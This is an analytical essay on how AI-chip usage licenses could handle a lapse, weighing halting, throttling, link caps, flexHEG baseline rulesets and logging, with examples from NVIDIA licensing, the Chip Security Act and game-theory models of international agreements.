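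US lawmakers have treated kill switches on chips more cautiously than those on AI models. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed chip-security rules with a proviso, like the one in the Chip Security Act, that nothing in them directs the government to require kill switches. A month later, two House members proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). A developer can switch off one model and leave everything else on the same chips running, so a mistaken shutdown would do less damage than mistakenly halting the chips. But this works only if the developer cooperates, and usage licenses are meant for uncooperative chip owners.

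Halting also gives the issuer more leverage than any other response. An owner who loses all use of the chips the day the licenses end has little time to appeal and a strong reason to accept the issuer's demands, even those unrelated to how the chips are used. If the chips still partly worked, the owner could hold out longer while disputing the refusal to renew.

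## Deciding whether to slow or restrict the chip instead

How long an owner could go without a license depends on what the chips can still do without one. Throttling slows a chip, while a restricted mode either cuts its links to other chips or stops it from running most programs. These three limits affect different owners and fail in different ways.

O'Gara and colleagues allow for either shutdown or "reduced capacity" once a license is spent. Adapting a list by RAND, they match parts of a chip to the work that needs them. Arithmetic units do the matrix multiplication that almost all AI work relies on, so slowing them slows nearly all of it. The links between chips carry data for training runs and for models too large for one chip, so slowing them has little effect on smaller jobs. The connection to the host computer carries checkpoints and training data, and slowing it would make it harder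 for an owner to save work after a lapse.

They also list open research questions about licensing: whether existing firmware protections would resist this kind of tampering, how to check licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips, what to meter, how much each license should allow, and how to issue licenses. Elsewhere they call for work on how owners might get around a throttle on current chips. They do not compare the possible throttles, but simple arithmetic is enough for much of that comparison.

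### What a slower chip can still do

If a chip keeps a fraction f of its normal speed after its license lapses, a job on the same number of chips takes 1/f times as long, and N throttled chips do as much work as f × N chips at full speed. At 10% speed, a ten-day run takes 100 days, and 10,000 chips do the work of 1,000.

The table shows how long a training run of 10^26 operations would take if each chip normally performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and the work divides perfectly among the chips.

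| Chips | Full speed | 10% speed | 1% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A throttle cuts every owner's computing power by the same fraction, but what an owner can still train depends on how much computing power is left. An owner with a million chips running at 10% speed could still finish the run in a month, while a university lab with eight chips would have the equivalent of less than one full-speed chip.

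To prevent an owner from finishing a run of C operations within T seconds, a designer would need to set f below C/(N × r × T), where r is the number of operations a chip normally performs each second. For a run of 10^26 operations and a period of one year, the limit is about 8% for an owner with 100,000 chips and 0.8% for an owner with a million. If every chip slowed to 0.8%, the lab's one-day job would take 125 days. An issuer could instead give larger owners licenses that set a lower speed after expiry. But a large owner might then register the chips under several companies, much as the smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to hide the buyer's identity.

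Throttling also preserves little output during an outage. A chip running at 10% speed still loses 90% of its normal output. The greater benefit is that the chip can still copy its memory to the host computer, so the state of a run doesn't get stuck on the chip, as it might after a halt. If copying slowed by the same factor, a save that normally takes 30 seconds would take five minutes.

If only a few licenses lapse, throttling can do more damage than halting. In synchronous training, one chip running at 10% speed in a run of 10,000 would slow the other 9,999 to the same speed. The owner would lose as much computing as if 9,000 chips had halted. The operator can replace the slow chip with a spare, but has to find it first, and a slow chip that returns correct results may be harder to notice than a halted one. A throttled chip should therefore report its lapse as clearly as a halted chip would.

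On a slowed chip, a service with a response-time limit may fail outright. Suppose a chatbot normally answers in three seconds and its users give up after ten. At 10% speed, an answer takes 30 seconds. Adding more throttled chips would let the operator serve more people, but each would still wait about 30 seconds unless the operator could split every answer across more chips. If requests keep the chips busy 60% of the time at full speed, then at 10% speed the chips receive six times as much work as they can do, and the operator also has to turn away five requests in six. Work without a deadline, such as transcribing an archive of recordings, would only finish later.

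### How NVIDIA throttles unlicensed virtual GPUs

NVIDIA already sells a product, the virtual GPU, that slows down without a license. A virtual GPU is a share of a physical GPU that software assigns to a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a server. The license covers NVIDIA's software, not the chip, so the comparison to a chip license is inexact. However, the sample machine in NVIDIA's documentation does run on an H100, an AI chip.

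According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, part of its current documentation for AI computing, a virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to "an idle level". A machine that had a license and then lost contact with the license server keeps full capability for seven days by default, and customers who run their own license server can change that period. In both cases, full capability returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid license.

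According to NVIDIA's current guide, the performance of its graphics products drops after 20 minutes without a license and drops further after 24 hours. Version 16 of NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* gives the details. After 20 minutes, the software limits the display to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the limit falls to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working. The software also restricts the GPU resources available to the machine, so some applications fail to start or run properly.

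NVIDIA has tried other responses. Its *GRID Licensing Guide* describes an early version in which virtual GPUs ran at full capability without a license, and Windows users saw a warning each time a virtual GPU failed to get one. By version 8, according to NVIDIA, an unlicensed virtual GPU ran at reduced capability from the moment it started, including the 3-frame limit. The staged decline falls between these two. It gives an administrator time to fix a faulty connection but still makes it impractical to go on without paying.

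For AI work, though, the eventual result is close to a halt. A GPU that has slowed to an idle level, or whose CUDA programs fail, is useless for training a model. NVIDIA's experience therefore supports a short period of reduced or full function as a warning, but provides little evidence about running chips for months at 10% speed, for example.

NVIDIA also has an easier task than an issuer of chip licenses would. It wants customers to pay, and can rely on contracts to make most of them do so. For some uses of its graphics products, it relies on the license agreement alone, and the software reports a valid license without checking for one. According to the version 16 guide, the 20 minutes begin when the virtual machine starts, so a user could apparently get another 20 minutes by restarting it. Few businesses would tolerate such frequent restarts, but a smuggler whose training run saves its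 progress might.

### Limiting the links between chips

Limiting a chip's speed slows one enormous training run and thousands of small jobs alike, while limiting the links between chips mainly affects work spread across many chips.

The simplest way to slow or restrict the chip is to slow its links to other chips. If a job spends a fifth of its time moving data between chips and cannot compute while doing so, cutting the links to 10% of their speed makes the job take 2.8 times as long (0.8 for the computing plus 2 for the data). A job that runs on a single chip takes no longer than before.

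O'Gara and colleagues describe two stricter versions, neither designed specifically for a lapse. One groups a fixed set of chips into a pod, with fast links inside and very little bandwidth to the outside. The other gives every chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many other chips it may exchange data with, which only a trusted body such as a regulator can change. The adjustable cap suits licensing better because a valid license could raise it, and it could fall back when the license ended without anyone having to send a message that the owner might block.

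Petrie and Aarne show how encryption could enforce such a cap. Their design is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG: a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and a second processor, which controls what the chip may do. In one version, a cluster would form as follows:

1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. The second processor on each device asks an outside authority for permission, and receives a certificate and the public keys of the approved recipients.
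3. It generates a random key for encrypting its outgoing data, and sends that key to those recipients in a form only they can read.
4. The recipients load the key and can then decrypt the data.

A chip outside the approved cluster would receive only unreadable data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. After its license lapses, a chip could fall back on a short list of neighbors stored in its memory.

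The weak point is that an owner may be able to join several small clusters into a large one. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who tampered with a few devices could use them to pass training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate. This would be much cheaper than tampering with every chip. The owner could also route data through the host computers, though this would be slower.

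Decentralized training needs much less communication between clusters, so it might make tampering unnecessary. Suppose each cluster has to send two bytes for each of a model's 400 billion parameters, or 800 gigabytes, over a link limited to one gigabit a second. Each exchange would take about an hour and three quarters. If the clusters exchanged updates after every 20-second step, they would spend more than 99% of their time waiting. If they exchanged updates only every 500 steps, they would compute for about two and three quarter hours between exchanges, or 61% of the time. A designer could tighten the limit on outside bandwidth, but a legitimate service also needs some of that bandwidth to reach its users. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralized training to weaken limits on cluster size more than licensing. That is true if a lapsed license stops or slows each chip, but a license whose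 lapse only cut the links would have the same weakness as a limit on cluster size.

A link cap low enough to prevent large training runs could also stop legitimate work that depends on links among many chips, such as serving a large model or simulating the weather. Replacing broken chips is another difficulty, because a fixed pod accepts only its original chips. O'Gara and colleagues list how to swap chips securely as an open question.

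### The baseline ruleset

The most developed proposal for a restricted mode is the baseline ruleset, a fixed set of rules that a flexHEG device would revert to if the issuer did not renew its license. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a "bill of rights" because it would always allow some computation, whatever the issuer decided.

The first is work on small clusters. The limit could be set so that a cluster can't do anything highly dangerous, or so that malicious actors could easily get as much computing power from chips without the mechanism. The second standard is easier to defend, since a stricter limit would inconvenience honest owners while doing little to stop anyone else. With 64 chips, for example, an owner could perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in a year, less than 1% of a 10^26-operation run. Each device would have to confirm that its cluster was within the size limit and had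 too little outside bandwidth to join a larger one.

Even then, the device would have little information about activity outside it. Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could build a large system from separate neural networks that rarely communicate, and a chip running one of them could not easily detect that the network was part of a larger system. They expect the whole system to perform worse as its parts get smaller, so a size limit that allowed for this could still work.

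The other permitted kind of work is any workload that an authority has signed as safe, such as answering queries with a specific model and specific safeguards, or running a commonly used simulation. Approved work would run without a license, even on a cluster too large for unapproved programs. If authorities approved most popular models, most chips that serve users might never need a license, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. If a data center's licenses lapsed, a hospital could keep sending scans to an approved model there, but a large training run would stop.

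Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that such a guarantee would prevent anyone from universally censoring small models, since any chip could run them. States might also accept shared control over the rules more readily if a disagreement left their chips in restricted mode instead of locked. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could even allow one another a veto over chips used for research and development, while chips that serve users kept running under the baseline ruleset. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely, so the guarantee would matter more to people who use AI models than to those who build the largest ones.

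The approvals also create a risk because they cannot be revoked. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release, and that a state able to approve its own workloads could undermine an international agreement. An authority that took these risks seriously would approve few models, so the guarantee would protect few users.

### Recognizing permitted work

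To enforce a list of approved workloads, a chip has to identify what it is running. It could accept only the exact program and model that an authority had signed, but then every revised model would need a new approval. A developer could instead declare all the operations in advance for the chip to check. Petrie and Aarne say this suits a model that performs the same steps for every input. It does not suit mixture-of-experts models, whose operations cannot be listed in advance because the parts of the model that run depend on the input.

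A looser approach is to use a classifier that infers the type of work from signs such as power consumption, memory use and traffic patterns between chips. The classifier would sometimes block permitted work and sometimes allow forbidden work. A developer whose permitted work was blocked might have to reveal confidential details to prove the mistake. An owner who wanted to run forbidden work could keep altering the program until the classifier allowed it. Petrie and Aarne note that these alterations would make the program less efficient, which might be enough to deter owners in some cases.

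NVIDIA's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining is another analogy. It involved no license, but it slowed the chip only for a certain type of work. Miners were buying up GeForce cards meant for video games. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the software drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half, while games would run normally.

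The limiter worked for less than a month. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that in March, NVIDIA released a driver for developers that, in the company's words, "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limit. With this driver, people could mine at full speed in some cases. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) infers from miners' efforts to get around the limiter that it had other defenses, including checks for whether the card had a monitor attached and whether it used the narrow type of connection common in mining machines. A gamer's card would normally pass both checks, but a miner could try to make a card look like a gamer's.

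NVIDIA fixed the error only for new cards, so cards already sold could keep using the faulty driver. Cards shipped from mid-May 2021 would not accept it, and Smith thinks this is probably because NVIDIA had blown one or two eFuses in each. The company also extended the limiter to newly made cards of three other models, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

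Miners kept looking for a way around the limiter. In May 2022, the mining-software company NiceHash said its program could fully remove the limit on some cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). Cibean, in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, reported that the program restored full mining speed on most of the limited cards. By then Ethereum was expected to switch soon to a system that did not need mining, so the limiter had held back at least some miners for much of the time between its release and the expected end of Ethereum mining.

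NVIDIA's limiter had to recognize a single, publicly known algorithm. A chip that permitted small models and blocked large training runs would have to distinguish workloads that use much the same operations, and developers keep changing how they train models. However, the limiter relied heavily on drivers, which users install themselves. A flexHEG device would have a sealed enclosure and a dedicated processor, which might be harder for an owner to bypass. These would protect the workload classifier from tampering but would not make it more accurate.

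### Errors that nobody can reliably fix

The old RTX 3060 cards illustrate the main objection the flexHEG researchers raise against their own baseline ruleset. The chip uses this ruleset when it has no license, so the issuer cannot force owners to install a correction by making it a condition of new licenses. An owner content with the baseline ruleset loses nothing by ignoring the correction. If a bug let owners link a thousand chips when the rules allowed 64, the owners most interested in using the bug would be the least likely to fix it. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside of any fallback version.

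If the issuer cannot withdraw the baseline, it cannot fix mistakes in it either. The issuer could keep the power to change the baseline, for example by making it expire too, but the chips would then stop if the issuer refused to renew it, and owners would no longer have a guarantee.

Petrie and Aarne also consider a simpler irrevocable minimum, in which the chip runs at partly reduced performance, but they find it hard to choose the level. Refusing a license restrains no one if the minimum is too generous, and the owner might as well have no minimum if it is too strict. Throttling makes the choice harder because 10% speed can be too generous for the owner of a million chips and too strict for the owner of eight. A limit on cluster size avoids this problem of scale as long as owners can't join their clusters together.

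The right baseline level will also change. Aarne and Petrie, discussing rules that can only become looser, note that better algorithms could eventually make even computations below a fixed threshold dangerous. They add that older chips without the mechanism would create the same problem anyway. The baseline would therefore do the most harm where few of these older chips were available, because the computing it permanently allows would then be a larger share of all unrestricted computing power.

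Early flexHEG devices may lack a baseline ruleset. Aarne and Petrie expect that building one in would be technically very challenging, though manufacturers could perhaps add it in a later update. Owners would have good reason to install that update, because it would let them keep some use of their devices after a license lapses. Until then, the simplest alternative to halting would be to run the chip at a fixed lower speed, which requires no information about neighboring chips or the workload.

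## Deciding whether to record unlicensed use and let it run

A chip that halts, slows down or cuts its links when its license lapses penalizes every owner whose renewal fails to arrive, even if a server fault caused the failure. A chip that only records its unlicensed use keeps working normally, and people decide later whether the owner did anything wrong.

A chip cannot tell whether the issuer refused to renew its license or an outage prevented the renewal. Reading the record later helps, because someone who reads it after a month can compare it with the issuer's list of refusals and server failures and disregard any unlicensed use that an outage explains.

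### What the chip would record

Petrie's firmware design already contains many of the necessary parts. The chip has its own device ID and a record of the licenses it has used, and its meter could count upward after a lapse instead of stopping the chip at zero. A logging system might then work like this:

1. When the last license runs out, the chip stores that license's ID and starts counting unlicensed cycles.
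2. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number by way of the owner.
3. The chip signs an attestation that contains the random number, its device ID, its firmware version and the count.
4. The owner returns the attestation, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer registered for that chip.

The random number stops the owner from handing over an old attestation made before the lapse.

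A chip needs its own secret key to sign records, but not to check a license. An owner who extracted that key could forge records showing no unlicensed use for as long as they liked. If every chip had a different key, the owner would at least have to repeat the extraction for each one.

The count also has to survive a loss of power. The chip could store it in the one-way fuses that Petrie suggests for recording used licenses, but it may have few to spare. If it blew one fuse for every 10^15 unlicensed cycles, or about six days of continuous running, an owner could avoid being recorded by restarting the chip every five days. Blowing a fuse at the start of each unlicensed session would prevent this, but frequent restarts would soon use up the fuses, and the chip would then have to halt or run unrecorded.

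Inspectors could read a random sample of chips instead of every one. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random one in a thousand finished flexHEG devices for flaws and tampering, and the same arithmetic applies to reading logs. If inspectors read a random fraction p of all chips, and n chips have run without a license, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At one in a thousand, the chance is about 6% for 64 unlicensed chips, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Inspectors sampling at this rate would catch nearly every large unlicensed training run and miss most small jobs, as long as they had a complete list of chips and the owner could not choose which ones they read.

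The inspectors could work for the issuer, the chipmaker, a government or an international body. The issuer can most easily check whether a lapse coincided with one of its own outages. But an owner who blames the issuer for the lapse would want someone else to read the log, and an owner who considers how much computing it does a trade secret might too.

### Deterrence instead of prevention

The record does not stop any computation. An owner whom the issuer has refused can keep every chip running, and has a reason to stop only if a penalty is likely. A purely calculating owner would carry on whenever the gain exceeded the penalty multiplied by the chance of being penalized. If the unlicensed work was worth $10 million and that chance was one in ten, the penalty would have to be more than $100 million to deter this owner.

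Recording unlicensed use and letting the chip run protects people only if the record reaches an inspector and somebody can identify and punish the owner. The harm must also take longer to happen than it takes to find the unlicensed use and respond.

Whether inspectors can step in soon enough depends on the harm. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips about a month. Inspectors who read the logs every three months could well arrive after the model was complete, while weekly readings would leave them about three weeks to step in. A million chips would finish the same run in three days, before most weekly readings. Misusing an existing model can take far less computing. Aarne and Petrie note that even a few compromised chips could be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or deployment. They add that one chip might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the controlled system,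 and a later fine would not reverse the copying.

### A cloud company, a smuggler and a state

A cloud company is the easiest of the three to deter because it has known buildings and assets that a court can seize, and it will want more chips next year. The issuer could refuse to sign the next batch of licenses until the company had handed over its logs. The main difficulty is that a log identifies the chip but not its user, who may be renting it from another country. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that one bill pending in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, also covers Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. To identify users, inspectors would need the company's rental records as well as the chips' logs. They would also have to read the logs often, because a large cloud company is one of the few owners with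 enough chips to finish a very large run between inspections.

The record probably never arrives from smugglers, who have no reason to return an attestation because their chips keep working without one. A missing attestation is still a clue if inspectors know who last owned the chip, but that owner may be a shell company. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four US federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork helped move NVIDIA chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars to China. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a ring that exported at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Amo. Logs could help prosecutors convict middlemen like these, but the final user in China would keep the computing power and would probably be out of a US court's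 reach.

Logs could also have helped settle sooner whether AI chips were being diverted. In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a remark quoted in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. On 3 December 2026, he told the same committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips. He added that the company could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia CEO Tells Senators Computers With Its Chips Are Being Smuggled* (2026). If each chip had been required to send regular attestations, there would have been a list of the chips that had stopped sending them.

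A state is easy to identify but hard to punish. It can refuse to admit inspectors or claim that it no longer has the chips. Aarne and Petrie, discussing chips that must prove which firmware they are running, warn that a state could say some were lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data center. No court can fine a major power, so the penalty has to come from other states, such as by abandoning the agreement themselves.

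### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game-theory model to examine when that threat is enough. They compare two kinds of agreement between states whose AI chips are flexHEG devices. Under a verification-based agreement, the devices provide evidence of how each state uses them, but a state can still break the rules. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the devices refuse to run work that breaks the rules. Recording unlicensed use and letting it run resembles the verification-based agreement, while halting the chip resembles the ruleset-based one.

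The model has two rival states or blocs. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly violate it (defect) to get ahead in AI. When one detects that the other has defected, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race without restrictions. The agreement is stable if neither state gains by defecting first, which is the case when:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

- U(W) is the value a state places on winning the race, meaning that it gains a decisive technological advantage and avoids catastrophe. The scale sets the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0.
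- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it was the first to defect, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe.

The left side is what a state can expect from defecting, and the 1 on the right is what it gets from cooperating.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.35, so the agreement is stable if P(W|D), a defecting state's chance of winning, is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. If its rival detected the violation almost at once, neither would have much of a lead and the chance would be close to 0.5. The value of defecting would then be about 0.68, well below the 1 needed to make it worthwhile. Verification therefore has to be fast enough to keep the first defector's lead small.

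The threshold is sensitive to the two inputs, as these values from the same formula show:

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) | Cooperation is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

In the last row, a state would gain by defecting even if its rival noticed immediately. With P(doom) at 0.1, this is true whenever U(W) is above about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two views of what states want. U(W) would be near 1 for states that are mostly content with what they have, and between 2 and 10 for states that value extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount. For most of the range from 2 to 10, even immediate detection would not keep the agreement stable unless the risk of catastrophe was much higher than 10%.

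Their figure for P(doom) starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise it to 10% because an uncoordinated race would presumably be more dangerous, and because the survey probably did not capture lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war. Rearranging the condition shows that defection is pointless, whatever the chance of winning, once P(doom) reaches 1 − 1/U(W), or one in three when U(W) is 1.5.

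One drawback of verification is that it leaves both states with large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could use for forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and expect that it could start an extremely fast and dangerous race. The danger might also help hold the agreement together, since defecting is less attractive when the probability of catastrophe is higher.

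Enforcement prevents violations as long as the mechanism works. But if one state bypasses it, the other state's chips are still restricted, so the defector may gain a much larger lead than it would under verification. Suppose a bypass raised P(W|D) to 0.8. With the other values from the example, defecting would be worth 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable. A state that had to tamper with each chip by hand would pull ahead only gradually, whereas a firmware flaw might unlock many chips at once. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make states less willing to sign.

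The comparison is incomplete because the condition does not include the chance of finding a bypass. A state can defect at any time under verification, but under enforcement it has to defeat the hardware first, which it might never manage to do. So the model shows how enforcement can be less stable after a bypass, but not that it is less stable overall.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several other simplifications. The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, though a state would surely prefer being conquered to being destroyed. This makes defection somewhat more tempting than the formula implies. The model also leaves out the option of giving up part of a long lead to proceed more safely.

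For licensing, the most important simplification is that any detected violation ends the agreement. In practice, many cases would be ambiguous, from a refused inspection to a secret data center. A renewal outage would add more by leaving unlicensed use in the logs of a state that had done nothing wrong. If its rival treated every such entry as a betrayal, a server failure could end the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think states could recover from small violations, for example if the violator accepted more intrusive inspections for a while, but that rebuilding trust could be hard.

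### The Chip Security Act

The nearest case in current policy is the US Chip Security Act, which relies on detecting and punishing violations. It involves no usage license, and it would track where a chip is rather than how much it computes. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, the most recent detailed text available, would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported data-center AI chips have a way to check whether anyone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. This could be periodic audits, periodic attestations from a US-headquartered company or another body Commerce considers reliable, or timed signals between the chip and a trusted server. Violations would fall under existing export-control law and its penalties. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, says that a chip checked by timed signals would "continue processing AI workloads exactly as designed" even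 after somebody had moved it.

The June text does not explicitly give Commerce the power to disable chips. Its proviso on kill switches and geofencing, which would tie a chip's operation to its location, stops short of a ban. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. An official who wanted usage licenses might try to rely on that clause and on the power to require further mechanisms later, but opponents would cite the proviso.

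A change in the act's wording between March and June made it less certain that the record would reach an inspector. The March committee text, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to issue a rule under which it would receive a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June amendment, the rule only "may include" such a requirement. Smuggled chips are the most likely to stop responding, so without mandatory reports the act would be weakest against the smuggling its supporters most want it to stop. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that audits need only be "periodic". Owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits.

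The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA had privately said it could implement chip tracking. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he described its representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine.

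Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he supports the act and was recalling a private conversation. But the Center for AI Safety also quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and NVIDIA has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking tool. Tracking chips therefore looks feasible when their owners cooperate. The association's doubts are more convincing for owners who disconnect or tamper with their chips.

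The act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it would go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill along with two other chip bills. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington condemned the plan. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to the addition. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says congressional leaders could release the defense bill within days. The bill's wording on kill switches could still differ from the June text.

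In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act included only the tracking requirement. According to Newsroom America, he now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect.

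## Setting the license length, reserve and grace period

How long a chip can run before its license lapses matters unless the chip only records unlicensed use. An honest owner wants that time to outlast any outage, while an issuer that has refused a renewal wants it to be short. The chip cannot distinguish an honest owner from a refused one, so both get the same running time. But some settings serve honest owners far better than other settings do, without giving refused owners any extra time.

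### Outage tolerance and stopping delay

For a chip in constant use, the outage tolerance (the shortest interruption of renewals that could stop it) and the stopping delay (the longest it can run after the issuer decides to refuse) both follow from four settings, here measured in days:

- L is how long a full license lasts.
- R is the time between renewals, each of which brings the license back to its full length.
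- S is the reserve, meaning the running time in valid licenses that the owner has stored and not yet used.
- G is the grace period, the extra time the chip runs after the license and the reserve have run out.

Just after a renewal, the chip can run for L + S + G without another message from the issuer. Just before the next renewal it has used R of those days, and L − R + S + G remain. An outage can begin at any moment, so the owner can count only on the smaller number. The issuer may decide to refuse just after it has renewed, so it has to plan for the larger one:

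Outage tolerance = L − R + S + G

Stopping delay = L + S + G

The two differ only by R. Some examples:

| License (L) | Renewed every (R) | Reserve (S) | Grace (G) | Outage tolerance | Stopping delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 0 | 2 days | 2 days | 9 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 0 | 2 days | 8 days | 9 days |
| 9 days | 1 day | 0 | 0 | 8 days | 9 days |
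| 1 day | 1 day | 6 days | 2 days | 8 days | 9 days |

If a chip renews a seven-day license once a week and has two days of grace, a server outage from Friday evening to Monday morning could stop it, while an owner who is refused renewal could run it for nine days. Renewing the same license daily raises the outage tolerance from two days to eight and leaves the stopping delay at nine. Frequent renewal therefore helps legitimate users with almost no loss of control. However, the tolerance never exceeds the delay, so an issuer that insists on stopping refused chips within nine days has to accept that a ten-day outage will stop every chip.

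The last three rows give identical results because a day of license, a day of reserve and a day of grace all count the same. A separate grace period is useful only if the chip behaves differently during it, for example by warning the owner or slowing down. Two days of grace at 10% speed would give an owner who was refused renewal only about five hours of full-speed computing, while an honest owner would have two days to save work and find out what went wrong.

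Delivery also takes time. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let owners receive licenses on physical media, which suits a data center with no outside connection. If a courier takes a day and the license period starts when the issuer signs, the tolerance in the third row falls from eight days to seven, while the delay remains nine days.

Hardware is mostly what limits frequent renewal. Issuing one license a day to each of a million chips would take only about 12 signatures a second. But the chip in Petrie's firmware design checks for a new license only at start-up or when the old one runs out, so it can't top up a half-used license. The owner would need short licenses and a larger reserve, as in the last row, and every license uses up one of the chip's scarce fuses. If a chip has 100 fuses and must last five years, each license must cover at least 18 days. With one such license in reserve, the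 tolerance is about 18 days and the delay about 37. With plenty of secure memory, one-day licenses and an 18-day reserve would give the same tolerance and a delay of 19 days.

### How much computing fits into the delay

The significance of a stopping delay depends on how much computation the chips can do in that time. If N chips each perform r useful operations a second, a delay of D seconds lets an owner who has been refused renewal perform N × r × D more operations. For 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a nine-day delay allows about 3 × 10^25 operations. The table gives totals for other delays and fleet sizes at the same speed per chip.

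| Stopping delay | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 9 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

These totals could be too low, because Petrie and Aarne give an H100's peak as 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, about five times the speed assumed here.

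In nine days, 100,000 chips can do a substantial part of a frontier training run. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes him as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and relays a clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining. So a refused owner with 100,000 chips could complete the last third of a run of 10^26 operations, or perhaps all of a smaller run that still produced a very capable model. The nine-day total is also three times the 10^25 operations at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as posing "systemic risks", as the research organization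 Epoch AI notes.

Nine days may cover a smaller share of the training run for Anthropic's strongest models. Replying to the same post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers most of the year's models, so the largest could have used more computation. His guess, as an outsider, is 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Fable 5.0, in which case nine days would cover only a tenth of the run. Even if he is right, the delay matters most near the end of a run, and an owner who expected a refusal could try to have the run nearly finished by then.

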